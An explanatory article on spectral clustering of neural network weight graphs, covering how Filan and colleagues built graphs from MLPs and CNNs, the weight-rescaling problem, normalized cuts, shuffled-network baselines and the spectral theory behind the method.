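# Spectral clustering of neural network weight graphs and comparison with shuffled networks

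## The question, and the background it needs

Spectral clustering of weight graphs looks for parts inside a trained neural network. It treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the lines between them, and splits the neurons into groups. The network is clusterable to the extent that connections are strong within groups and weak between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied this method mostly to ordinary image classifiers, whose designers had not tried to divide them into modules. Are such networks clusterable, and are they more clusterable than they would be if the same weights were shuffled at random?

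Any unevenness in a network's weights produces some clusterability. If most weights in a layer are tiny and a few are large, some sets of neurons will be better connected than others wherever the large weights land, and an algorithm that searches for the best split will find those sets. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies of itself in which they had shuffled the weights. Fully connected networks trained with pruning or dropout were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Results for convolutional networks varied considerably with the network and how it was trained.

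### Neurons, weights and graphs

A neural network is a large function made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. Training means running labeled examples through the network, measuring the error with a loss function, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. In an image classifier, the first layer holds the pixels, the last gives one score per class, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

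In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The standard MLP in Filan and colleagues' experiments has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. It has 1,818 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, and just under 400,000 weights, which is far too many to find groups by eye.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) instead slides small learned filters across the image, so the same filter can detect an edge or a patch of color anywhere in it. The map of one filter's responses is called a channel. Later layers take channels as input and produce new ones. In the graph of a CNN, the nodes are channels instead of neurons.

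Three changes to training recur in the experiments: dropout, pruning and weight penalties. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which reduces overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely to do well on new ones). Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Filan and colleagues trained their MLPs normally for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while raising the share of zero weights from 50% to 90%, which left the standard MLP with about 40,000 nonzero weights. Weight penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. An L1 penalty sums their absolute values and tends to drive many of them close to zero, while an L2 penalty sums their squares and so penalizes large weights most heavily.

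A weighted graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs, and each edge has a number for its strength. In a graph of a company's phone calls, the nodes would be employees and the number on each edge would be how many minutes two of them talked. Departments would probably show up as clusters. In a neural network's weight graph, the nodes are neurons and the number on each edge is the absolute value of the weight between two of them. Neurons in the same layer aren't directly connected, so a well-connected cluster has to span several layers.

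### Three senses of "modular"

People call a network modular for different reasons. One is that somebody designed it that way. Engineers have built networks with separate blocks and a mechanism that routes inputs among them, and others have fixed the division into modules by hand. Such designs usually need a non-standard architecture, which limits their use. Even an ordinary network is modular by design in the weak sense that an engineer can configure each layer separately. But Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the preprint that began this line of work, that a layer is not a module in the network-science sense, because a module must have many internal connections and a layer has none.

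A network can also be modular in its connections, whatever its designer intended. Training might leave strong weights within certain sets of neurons and weak weights between them. Spectral clustering of the weight graph measures only this kind of modularity. It uses the learned weights alone, without running the network on any inputs. Its result therefore does not depend on the choice of test inputs, but it also cannot show what a group of neurons responds to.

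The remaining sense concerns what the parts do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) call a network locally specialized to the extent that parts of it perform comprehensible sub-tasks of the overall task. Their example is a car detector that other researchers had found by hand inside an image classifier, built from neurons that respond to different parts of a car. Strong connections between neurons are a plausible sign that they perform a sub-task together, but do not guarantee it. For instance, two strong connections can cancel each other's effect, and the graph would still record both as strong.

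One case shows how the three senses might coincide. The first two layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, are split into two branches with no connections between them. Work by Chelsea Voss and colleagues, summarized in the Alignment Newsletter, found that the first layer of one branch tends to learn black-and-white stripe detectors, while the first layer of the other tends to learn detectors for broad areas of color. The same division appeared when researchers retrained the network, even on a different set of natural photographs. Here a separation in the architecture matches a separation in function. A natural hypothesis is that an unbranched network would learn much the same detectors and leave the weights between the two groups near zero. If so, the groups should be visible as clusters in its weight graph.

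### The papers

In 2018, Chihiro Watanabe and co-workers published a method for splitting layered networks into modules. Other researchers clustered neurons by their statistical behavior on data. According to Filan and colleagues, none of this earlier work compared networks trained in different ways, or showed that a trained network is more modular than an untrained one or than a random one with the same weights in each layer.

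The 2020 preprint made those comparisons for small MLPs trained on small images. The pruned networks often scored better than all 320 of their shuffled copies, and dropout strengthened the effect. The preprint nevertheless described the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also made a first attempt at the question of function by switching off groups of neurons and measuring how much accuracy the network lost.

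These two halves then became separate papers, and the preprint now carries a notice that both have superseded it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which added Stephen Casper as an author, covered the measurement of the graph. It extended the experiments to CNNs, including large published models trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs, and tested ways of making networks more clusterable. The new title also narrowed the claim. The authors had used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably in 2020, but the 2021 paper reported clusterability and said that it gives "hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

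Hod and colleagues studied the function of the groups that spectral clustering finds. They asked whether these groups matter more to accuracy than random groups of the same size in the same layer, and whether the neurons in a group respond to related features of the input. Their answer was a qualified yes, because the clustering found more highly important groups than expected by chance, but the typical group was not always more important than a random one.

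*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) combined the two investigations into a single pipeline, and Filan's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), has a chapter on each. More recent work, such as *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), has moved toward training for modularity from the start. The core measurements still come from image classifiers that are small or mid-sized by current standards, and Filan and colleagues left open whether other kinds of network would behave the same way.

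### Why the authors pruned

Most networks in use are not pruned. Filan and colleagues justify pruning theirs by pointing to biology, where pressure to limit the number of connections plausibly causes modularity.

The evidence for this comes from computer simulations in Clune, Mouret and Lipson's *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). Biologists agree that natural networks such as brains and metabolic pathways are modular, but disagree about why. The leading hypothesis is that environments keep changing the overall problem but not its sub-problems, which favors organisms that can rewire one part without disturbing the rest. Connections use material and energy and cause delays, so Clune and colleagues tested a simpler idea, that selection for less wiring might produce modules as a by-product even in an environment that never changes.

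They evolved small networks to decide whether an artificial retina of eight pixels showed an object on both its left and right halves. In one set of runs, selection favored only performance. In the other, it also favored a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. After 25,000 generations, the networks also selected for low connection cost had a modularity score, Q, of 0.42, against 0.18 for the others. Q compares the number of edges inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same number of edges, and is a different measure from the one Filan and colleagues use. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs into different modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. A cost based on the number of connections, which is closer to pruning, gave similar results.

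Clune and colleagues also found that a connection cost raised modularity on a task with no separable parts, though by less, and that randomly generated networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular regardless of performance. Sparse wiring thus favors modularity to some degree whatever a network has learned. A pruned network may look clusterable only because it is sparse, so the fair comparison is with equally sparse random networks. The analogy with biology is also limited because evolution in these simulations selected for both performance and low connection cost, whereas pruning removes the smallest weights until a preset share is gone. The simulations justify looking for clusters in pruned classifiers but provide very little evidence that they exist.

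A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter had a related worry about the 2021 paper: one could almost define pruning in terms of clusterability, which would make the main result less interesting. A co-author replied that expander graphs have very few edges and yet cannot be divided cleanly into clusters. The co-author conceded that expander graphs lack the layered shape of a neural network, so they prove only that sparsity and clusterability are different properties in general. The reply's stronger point was that the pruned networks were more clusterable than random networks with the same number of zeros. The contributor also objected that few people prune their networks in practice, and that objection still holds.

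### Why alignment researchers took an interest

If a network could be divided into parts using its weights alone, a person might inspect it part by part, combine the findings into an account of the whole, and perhaps even remove a part that does something unwanted. Filan connects this to goal misgeneralization, the worry that a network may behave well throughout training and then competently pursue a different goal in new situations. Testing on familiar inputs would miss this problem, but reading the network's computation might reveal it. Reading a network like a computer program, however, requires parts that are independent enough to make sense in isolation.

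The first paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, warned that people might mistake limited transparency for a high degree of it and feel falsely assured that a system was safe. It acknowledged that its own work gave almost no understanding of what any particular module did.

### The procedure in four steps

1. Make the graph. Each neuron or channel becomes a node, and the absolute strength of each connection becomes the weight of an edge.

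2. Cluster the graph. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the spectral clustering algorithm looks for a good division into that many. The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores the division: it is low when little of each group's connection strength crosses the group's border. A low n-cut taken by itself is what "absolute clusterability" means.

3. Shuffle and repeat. The researcher randomly permutes the weights within each layer, then clusters and scores the shuffled network in the same way as the original. Doing this many times (50 for most of the 2021 experiments) gives a range of n-cuts that the same weights produce when their arrangement is random.

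4. Interpret the comparison. How far the trained network's n-cut lies below those of its shuffled copies is its "relative clusterability". A large gap means that training has arranged the weights into groups beyond what their sizes alone would explain. Finding out what the groups do takes further experiments, such as switching a group off and seeing what the network can no longer recognize.

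## Turning a trained network into a graph

Spectral clustering works on a table with one number for each pair of nodes, so researchers must choose how to derive those numbers from a trained network. The choice is fairly natural for a fully connected network. A convolutional network requires several extra conventions, and there is no obvious choice for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

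### Fully connected networks

Filan and colleagues include the input pixels and the ten class scores as nodes in an MLP's graph. The entry in row i and column j of the adjacency matrix A is the absolute value of the weight between neurons i and j, or zero if they are not in adjacent layers. The edges have no direction, so A is symmetric.

Before pruning, slightly more than half of the standard MLP's edges (200,704 of 399,872) connect the pixels to the first hidden layer, so how that layer processes the image can greatly affect the clustering.

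Pruning sometimes removes every weight into and out of a neuron. Filan and colleagues leave such neurons out of the graph. These neurons no longer affect the network's output, and the clustering algorithm divides by each node's total edge weight, which would be zero for them. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights but kept some outgoing ones stays in the graph, even though its output no longer depends on the image.

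The matrix A contains the size of every weight, but it omits their signs, the direction of the computation and the biases. The biases matter because these networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A neuron with a large negative bias may output zero on almost every image, but its edges still have their full weight in the graph.

The sign of each weight is probably the most serious loss. Activity in one neuron raises the input to the next if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Hod and colleagues point out that a graph built from absolute values treats the two alike. They need non-negative edges because they use the standard form of spectral clustering, but other forms allow negative edges. The survey *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016) extends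 normalized cuts to such graphs by using absolute values to compute each node's total edge weight and keeping the signs elsewhere.

Taking the absolute values of the weights is defensible. The signed method treats a negative edge as evidence that two nodes are dissimilar, so it tends to separate them, but a neuron that suppresses another may well be part of the same computation. For instance, a detector for vertical lines might work partly by suppressing a response to horizontal ones. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) also take absolute values in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, because they want to know whether one neuron receives input from another, whatever the sign. The drawback is that a cluster found this way could consist of neurons that reinforce one another or of neurons that mostly cancel one another out.

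### Convolutional networks

In the graph of a CNN, each node is a channel in a hidden convolutional layer. The filter that produces an output channel has a separate two-dimensional slice of weights for each input channel. In the small CNN that Filan and colleagues trained, each slice is three by three. The weight of the edge between an input channel and an output channel is the L1 norm of the slice that connects them, which is the sum of the absolute values of the slice's weights.

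This sum ignores the spatial pattern in the slice. A slice with 1s down the left column and −1s down the right responds to vertical edges, while a slice with six 1s and three 0s responds to general brightness. Both produce a graph edge of weight 6. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which ignores the spatial pattern too. They found essentially similar results, so the choice of norm seems to matter little.

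Many CNNs put a batch-normalization layer between two convolutional layers. It subtracts a channel's average activation, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift. Once training ends, the average and σ are fixed, so the division and multiplication rescale the channel's incoming weights by a constant. Filan and colleagues include this rescaling in the edges by multiplying the weights by γ and dividing by σ. Hod and colleagues do nearly the same, but divide by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant. The graph omits the average and the learned shift, which act like biases. Because σ is computed from activations on the training images, the graph depends directly on those images as well as on the learned parameters.

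The graph of a CNN also leaves out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, which can hold most of the network's weights. In the small CNN, the three convolutional layers have 64 channels each, giving 192 nodes and 8,192 edges that summarize about 74,000 weights. The fully connected hidden layer has 128 neurons and between about 205,000 and 401,000 incoming weights, depending on how the convolutions treat the border of the image. An n-cut for this CNN therefore describes how its image filters connect to one another, but not whether the layers that do the final classification have separate parts. It is also not directly comparable with the n-cut of an MLP, whose graph runs from the pixels to the class scores.

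Skip connections need a further rule. In a ResNet, a common type of CNN, the output of one layer goes to the next layer and also to a later one. Hod and colleagues treat a unit that feeds several layers as separate neurons, one for each layer it feeds. This keeps the graph layered, but the copies carry the same activation and no weight connects them, so the algorithm can put them in different groups. Filan and colleagues measured three ResNets in 2021 without describing a rule for skip connections.

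### The rescaling problem

A more basic difficulty affects even the simplest MLP. Networks that compute exactly the same function can have different graphs.

The cause is that ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Suppose we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c. Its output is now c times as large on every input. If we also divide its outgoing weights by c, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. The network's outputs are the same for every image, but the weights of the neuron's incoming edges have been multiplied by c and those of its outgoing edges divided by c. Each hidden neuron can have its own c, so the standard MLP, with 1,024 hidden neurons, has 1,024 scales that can be changed without affecting what it computes.

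A toy network makes the effect visible. It has two inputs, a1 and a2, two hidden neurons, b1 and b2, and two outputs, c1 and c2. All weights are positive and all biases are zero. The edges a1–b1, a2–b2, b1–c1 and b2–c2 weigh 1, and the other four weigh 0.1. The network has two obvious groups, one made of a1, b1 and c1 and the other of a2, b2 and c2. Now multiply b1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10:

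| Edge | Original weight | Weight after rescaling b1 |
|---|---|---|
| a1–b1 | 1 | 10 |
| a2–b1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| a1–b2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a2–b2 | 1 | 1 |
| b1–c1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| b1–c2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| b2–c1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b2–c2 | 1 | 1 |

Before rescaling, the input a2 was ten times as strongly connected to b2 as to b1. Now its two edges are equal. The output c1 also has equal edges now, with a weight of 0.1 to each hidden neuron. Two of the six nodes therefore no longer clearly belong to either group, although the network computes exactly what it did before. Rescaling preserves the product of the weights along each path. For example, the path from a1 through b1 to c1 has a product of 1 × 1 in the original network and 10 × 0.1 in the rescaled one. But the graph contains only the individual edges, so the n-cut changes with the scale.

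Training with an L2 penalty would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided neuron. The squares of b1's incoming and outgoing weights add up to 2.02 in the original and about 101 in the rescaled version, so b1 adds much more to the penalty in the rescaled version. An L2 penalty pushes each neuron toward equal sums of squares for its incoming and outgoing weights. Without a weight penalty, rescaling a neuron this way doesn't change the loss, so its final scale depends on its starting weights and the course of training.

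Batch normalization solves only part of the problem. If all the weights into a channel grow tenfold, so does σ, and the edge stays the same. But we can still multiply γ and the learned shift by 10 and divide the channel's outgoing weights by 10, which changes the graph just as in the toy network.

Comparing the network with shuffled copies does not remove the difficulty either. Shuffling a layer scatters a neuron's unusually large incoming weights among all the neurons in that layer. The two versions of the toy network have different sets of weights to shuffle, so their baselines differ as well as their n-cuts. Rescaling can therefore change both absolute and relative clusterability.

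### Normalizing the weights

Filan and colleagues dealt with this problem in some experiments, where they added a term to the loss that rewards clusterability. They expected training to lower the loss by adjusting the free scales, because many near-zero weights make a graph easier to cut. They noted that such rescaling does not make a network more modular "in any real sense", so they normalized the network after each training step.

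Filan and colleagues describe their procedure in appendix A.10 of the 2021 paper. It goes through the hidden layers in order. For each neuron, it computes x, the square root of the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and the bias. It multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by √2/x, so that together they have norm √2, and multiplies the outgoing weights by x/√2 to compensate. If x is zero, the neuron always outputs zero, and the procedure sets its outgoing weights to zero. They took the value √2 from He initialization, a common way of choosing the starting weights of ReLU networks, because they wanted to keep its benefits.

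Both versions of the toy network normalize to the same graph. The edges a1–b1 and a2–b2 become 1.41, b1–c1 and b2–c2 become 0.71, and each of the other edges is a tenth as heavy as the strong edges in its layer, so the two groups are clear again. This normalization is still a convention. Normalizing the outgoing weights instead, or balancing incoming and outgoing weights, would also give a single graph for each set of rescaled networks, but the graph and its n-cut would be different.

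The main measurements probably did not use normalized weights. Filan and colleagues say they normalize the weights "when applying this regularizer", and their account of the main procedure goes from trained weights to graph to clustering without mentioning normalization. Filan's thesis repeats that account unchanged. The documentation for HumanCompatibleAI's *nn-clustering-pytorch* (2020), a separate code library from the group's research center at Berkeley, also mentions normalization alongside the clusterability penalty but not alongside building or clustering the graph. This is only indirect evidence, because the library is not the code released with the 2021 paper.

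If the main measurements used raw weights, each n-cut partly reflects how scale happened to be distributed among the neurons. Networks trained without a weight penalty are the most susceptible, because nothing in their loss constrained the scales. Normalizing the same trained networks and their shuffled copies, then clustering them again, would show how much the results depend on scale.

### Edges from activations or shared inputs

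Another method is to run the network and connect neurons that behave alike. Hod and colleagues did this with Spearman correlation, which ranks the inputs by how strongly each of two neurons responds and measures how well the two rankings agree. They chose rankings because the relationship between two neurons in a nonlinear network may not be linear. They computed the correlations on a validation set (images held out from training) and used their squares as edge weights. They used each neuron's value before ReLU, because ReLU erases the differences among negative values by setting them all to zero. For a convolutional channel, they first took the L1 norm of its activation map.

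This construction avoids the rescaling problem. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number changes the size of its responses but not their order, so the correlations stay the same. Squaring still discards the sign. The graph is also much denser, because neurons need not be in adjacent layers to be correlated. If every pair in the standard MLP had an edge, there would be about 1.65 million edges instead of 400,000. An edge no longer means that one neuron feeds into the other, since two neurons may be highly correlated just because both respond to dark backgrounds. A different set of images could also give a different graph.

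Hod and colleagues compared groups of neurons found using weight edges with groups found using activation edges. They also tried clustering each layer separately, using only its connections to the neighboring layers. To their surprise, they found no clear overall difference between the methods in how often groups stood out from random groups of neurons, but individual networks did differ. Their statistic for this comparison has an expected value of 0.98 if the groups are no better than random. In the MLP, groups scored 2.13 and 2.05 with weight edges, against 1.46 and 1.69 with activation edges, on a test of how much accuracy the network lost when a group was switched off. In a mid-sized CNN, activation edges did better on a test of how strongly a single artificial image could excite a whole group, scoring 2.34 and 2.67 against 1.46 and 1.00. Weight edges are thus not generally worse than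 activation edges, but the better choice may depend on the network and on what the researcher wants the groups for.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* distinguishes two ways to define functional similarity between units. An "upstream" measure compares how units respond to changes in the input, and a "downstream" measure compares how changes in the units' activations affect the output. Correlation between activations is an upstream measure. Two neurons could respond to the same images but affect the output quite differently.

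Qian and colleagues, who studied whether noise during training produces modules, built a separate graph for each layer from the weights alone. They took the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and scaled them to have norm 1. The edge between two neurons in the same layer is the cosine similarity of these scaled weights, which is 1 if the two sets of weights are identical and 0 if the neurons share no inputs from the previous layer. This suited their task, in which a small network had to learn four unrelated functions of four separate inputs, because each hidden layer of a cleanly modular solution would contain four sets of neurons, each fed by one input. The method finds groups within a layer, whereas Filan and colleagues' clusters have to span several layers.

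Scaling the incoming weights solves the rescaling problem for only one layer at a time. In the toy network, rescaling b1 leaves the similarity of b1 and b2 at 0.20, because the proportions of b1's incoming weights do not change. But the similarity of c1 and c2 rises from 0.20 to 0.71. Dividing b1's outgoing weights by 10 changes the proportions of the incoming weights of c1 and c2, and scaling each output's incoming weights to norm 1 does not restore them. The normalization in appendix A.10 avoids this by adjusting the outgoing weights as well.

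### What a transformer would need

None of these weight-based constructions applies directly to a transformer. HumanCompatibleAI's library, for example, handles ReLU networks made of fully connected and convolutional layers.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of block alternate, each reading from the stream and adding its results back to it. MLP blocks process each token separately, and attention blocks move information between tokens. The hidden neurons in an MLP block would make reasonable nodes, since each applies its own nonlinear function, much like a neuron in an image classifier. But it is hard to decide what to connect them to.

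The individual numbers in the residual stream aren't neurons, though they are the obvious candidates for nodes. With some adjustment for the normalization layers, one can rotate the whole stream and change every block's reading and writing weights to match, without changing the function the network computes. Suppose one neuron writes only to the first number in a stream of two, with weight 1, and another writes only to the second, so that they look completely separate in the graph. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each writes to both numbers with an absolute weight of about 0.71, and the graph no longer shows them as separate. This is a much worse form of the rescaling problem. A stream of 768 numbers, the size in the smallest version of GPT-2, can be rotated in 294,528 independent ways.

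Training does not choose among these rotations entirely at random. Filan's thesis cites work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues on why Adam, a common training algorithm, favors one set of axes for the stream over others. This might make a graph of the raw weights reproducible across training runs, but it would not show that each number in the stream does a distinct job.

The stream also runs through the entire network. If each of its numbers is a single node, that node becomes a hub connected to every block. If each number has a new node at every layer, one has to decide how strongly to connect the copies. Strong connections would probably make the clusters follow the stream, regardless of what the blocks do. Leaving the copies unconnected, as in Hod and colleagues' rule for skip connections, would leave out the fact that information can bypass a block unchanged.

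It may be better to leave out the residual stream and connect the MLP neurons directly. Each neuron adds to the stream along one direction, and each later neuron reads from the stream along another. The edge weight could be the absolute value of the dot product of these directions, which measures how much of the first neuron's output the second reads. Rotating the stream does not change this value. The graph would then have edges between every pair of MLP layers, and it would still need a rule for handling the neurons' scales and the normalization layers between them.

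Attention is harder to represent in a graph because how much each token draws on each other token depends on the text. Using the same weights, a head might connect a pronoun to a name three words back in one sentence and twenty words back in another, so no fixed edge can represent both connections. The individual dimensions inside a head are not natural nodes either, because the head compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Making each head a node would put large blocks of computation in the same graph as single neurons. Edges based on activations would avoid some of these choices for the MLP neurons, but correlating two neurons on the same token would miss any influence that attention carries from one token to another.

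## Splitting the graph and scoring the split

Filan and colleagues took the normalized cut and the algorithm that searches for a split with a low value of it from *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* by Shi and Malik (2000), a paper about dividing photographs into regions.

### The normalized cut

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group X is the sum of its neurons' degrees:

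d_i = Σ_j A_ij

vol(X) = Σ d_i, over all neurons i in X

An edge with both ends in the group adds its weight to the volume twice. An edge that leaves the group adds its weight once. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave X, the normalized cut of a division into k groups is

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its border.

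Dividing by volume is meant to prevent trivial splits. Suppose pruning has left a neuron with a single weight of 0.01. Splitting it off cuts only 0.01 of edge weight, so the split would look good if the score counted only the weight cut. Under the n-cut, the neuron's term is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the worst a group can get, because a lone neuron has no internal edges. This favors groups of roughly similar volume but doesn't guarantee them. A small group of neurons with almost no edges to the rest of the network still gets a term near zero, and such fragments can lower the whole score.

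In the toy network from the rescaling problem, the natural division follows the two lanes, {a1, b1, c1} and {a2, b2, c2}. Four edges of weight 0.1 run between the lanes, so the weight cut is 0.4. The degrees in each lane are 1.1, 2.2 and 1.1, so each lane has a volume of 4.4. The n-cut is therefore 2 × 0.4/4.4 = 0.18. Splitting the network by depth, with the two inputs in one group and the other four neurons in the other, scores much worse. All of the inputs' edge weight (2.2) runs between the groups, and the second group has a volume of 6.6, so the n-cut is 2.2/2.2 + 2.2/6.6 = 1.33.

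Multiplying every weight in a network by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, so general growth of the weights during training does not affect it, but rescaling a single neuron does. In the rescaled version of the toy network, the weight cut by the lane division is 1.21, the volumes are 21.41 and 5.21, and the n-cut is 0.289. Putting a1 and b1 in one group and the other four neurons in the other also cuts 1.21, but the volumes are 21.21 and 5.41, which now gives a slightly better n-cut of 0.281. So the rescaling changes the best division as well as its score, although the network still computes the same function.

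Some authors put a factor of 1/2 in front of the sum. The slides for the data-mining course *MATH 829* include it, and the book chapter *Spectral Clustering* leaves it out. Filan and colleagues also leave it out, so one has to halve their scores before comparing them with scores that include it.

### How to read a score

An n-cut of 8.9 is hard to interpret by itself, but Filan and colleagues show that the n-cut divided by k, the number of groups, is a probability. Suppose we cut every edge in the middle, leaving the neuron at each end with a stub that has the edge's full weight. We then pick one of the k groups uniformly at random, and pick one of that group's stubs with probability proportional to its weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that the stub's edge leaves the group.

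For the lanes of the toy network, this probability is 0.18/2, or about 9%. For the standard MLP, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and then pruned, the average n-cut at k = 12 is 8.88, which gives a probability of 74%. The shuffled copies average 9.18, or 76.5%. In both cases, about three quarters of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups, though the share is two or three percentage points lower in the trained network. That difference can be statistically very reliable even if the network doesn't look modular.

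Assigning neurons at random to k groups of equal size gives a reference score of about k − 1. Each edge has about a 1/k chance of joining two neurons in the same group, so about (k − 1)/k of each group's edge weight goes to other groups, and the score is the sum of these shares over the k groups. The reference score is therefore about 1 for two groups, 3 for four and 11 for twelve. A division scores higher, at k, if each group lies within a single layer, because the groups then have no internal edges.

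In a dense graph with fairly even weights, an algorithm can't do much better than this reference unless the graph has large-scale structure, because each neuron has so many edges that chance differences between splits nearly average out. The small CNN fits this description well. Before training, its n-cut at k = 12 was between 10.90 and 10.95 in Filan and colleagues' experiments. The untrained MLP scored lower, between 10.2 and 10.4, probably because of the widths of its layers, as the results for two groups suggest.

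### Turning the search into an eigenvector problem

The number of ways to divide the standard MLP's 1,818 neurons into just two groups has 547 digits. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Spectral clustering solves a related, much easier problem and converts the answer into groups.

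The case of two groups shows how this works. Give every neuron i a number f_i, and compute the ratio

Σ A_ij (f_i − f_j)² / Σ d_i f_i²

where the upper sum runs over all edges and the lower one over all neurons. The ratio is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. To rule out the useless answer in which all the numbers are equal, we also require that Σ d_i f_i = 0. If every neuron in one group has the same positive number and every neuron in the other has the same negative number, the ratio is exactly the n-cut of that division. Minimizing over two-valued assignments is therefore the original hard problem.

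The relaxation drops the two-value rule and allows the numbers to take any value. Standard linear algebra can then find the minimum. Every actual division is still among the candidates, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the best possible n-cut.

Let D be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and Filan and colleagues use the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, shows that the normalized Laplacian has no negative eigenvalues and has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the graph. A connected graph therefore has a single zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The eigenvector with the next-smallest eigenvalue solves the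 relaxed two-group problem, and that eigenvalue is the relaxed minimum.

For the toy network, the second eigenvector can be worked out by hand. An eigenvector can be multiplied by any constant, so only the proportions matter, and both versions below have b2 at −1:

| Neuron | Original network | After rescaling b1 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| b1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| c1 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| a2 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
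| b2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| c2 | −1.00 | −1.23 |

In the original network, the relaxed solution has only two values, one for each lane. Its eigenvalue is 0.18, equal to the n-cut of the lane division, which proves that no other two-way split scores lower. In the rescaled network, the values for c1 and a2 are together in the middle, consistent with each neuron now having equal edges to b1 and b2. The eigenvalue is 0.20, but no actual division scores that low. Grouping the neurons by how close their values are puts a1 and b1 on one side and the rest on the other, which is the division that scores 0.281. Checking all 31 two-way splits of the six neurons confirms that this is the lowest score.

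### The algorithm

For k groups, the same idea uses k eigenvectors at once:

1. Compute the normalized Laplacian of the weight graph.

2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

3. Use them as coordinates. A neuron's position is its entry in the first eigenvector, its entry in the second, and so on up to the kth. With k = 12, the standard MLP becomes a cloud of 1,818 points in 12-dimensional space (fewer if pruning has disconnected some neurons).

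4. Group the points with k-means, and score the resulting division of the neurons with the n-cut.

K-means clustering starts with k provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For two groups, one could instead split the neurons by the sign of their entries in the second eigenvector, but Valko, in *Graphs in Machine Learning*, says this rule is often too simple and that k-means is the usual practice. In the rescaled toy network, both methods happen to give the same split.

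The name "normalized spectral clustering" covers more than one algorithm. Filan and colleagues use Shi and Malik's, which clusters the points without rescaling them. A well-known alternative by Ng, Jordan and Weiss uses a symmetric form of the Laplacian and rescales every point to distance 1 from the origin before clustering, so that only its direction matters. The two algorithms can give different groups, and therefore different n-cuts, for the same network.

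### What the theory guarantees

The relaxation gives a lower bound on the n-cut, but a user would also like to know that a low eigenvalue implies a good division. For two groups, Cheeger's inequality provides this. Write φ for the share of a group's volume that leaves it, which is one term of the n-cut. Let ρ(2) be the lowest value that the larger φ can take when we choose two separate groups as well as possible, and let λ₂ be the second-smallest eigenvalue. Then

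λ₂/2 ≤ ρ(2) ≤ √(2λ₂)

The graph has a good two-way split exactly when λ₂ is close to zero. The toy network has λ₂ = 0.18, so ρ(2) must lie between 0.09 and 0.60. Its true value is 0.4/4.4 = 0.09, at the lower end of that range.

Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved a version for any number of groups. With λ_k the kth-smallest eigenvalue and ρ(k) defined in the same way for k separate groups,

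λ_k/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ O(k²) √λ_k

where O(k²) stands for some constant times k². A graph therefore has k well-separated groups only if it has k eigenvalues near zero, and if the eigenvalues are near enough to zero, the groups must exist. This result is the main theoretical reason to use the first k eigenvectors at all. Filan and colleagues also relied on it when they tried to make networks more clusterable by penalizing their eigenvalues during training.

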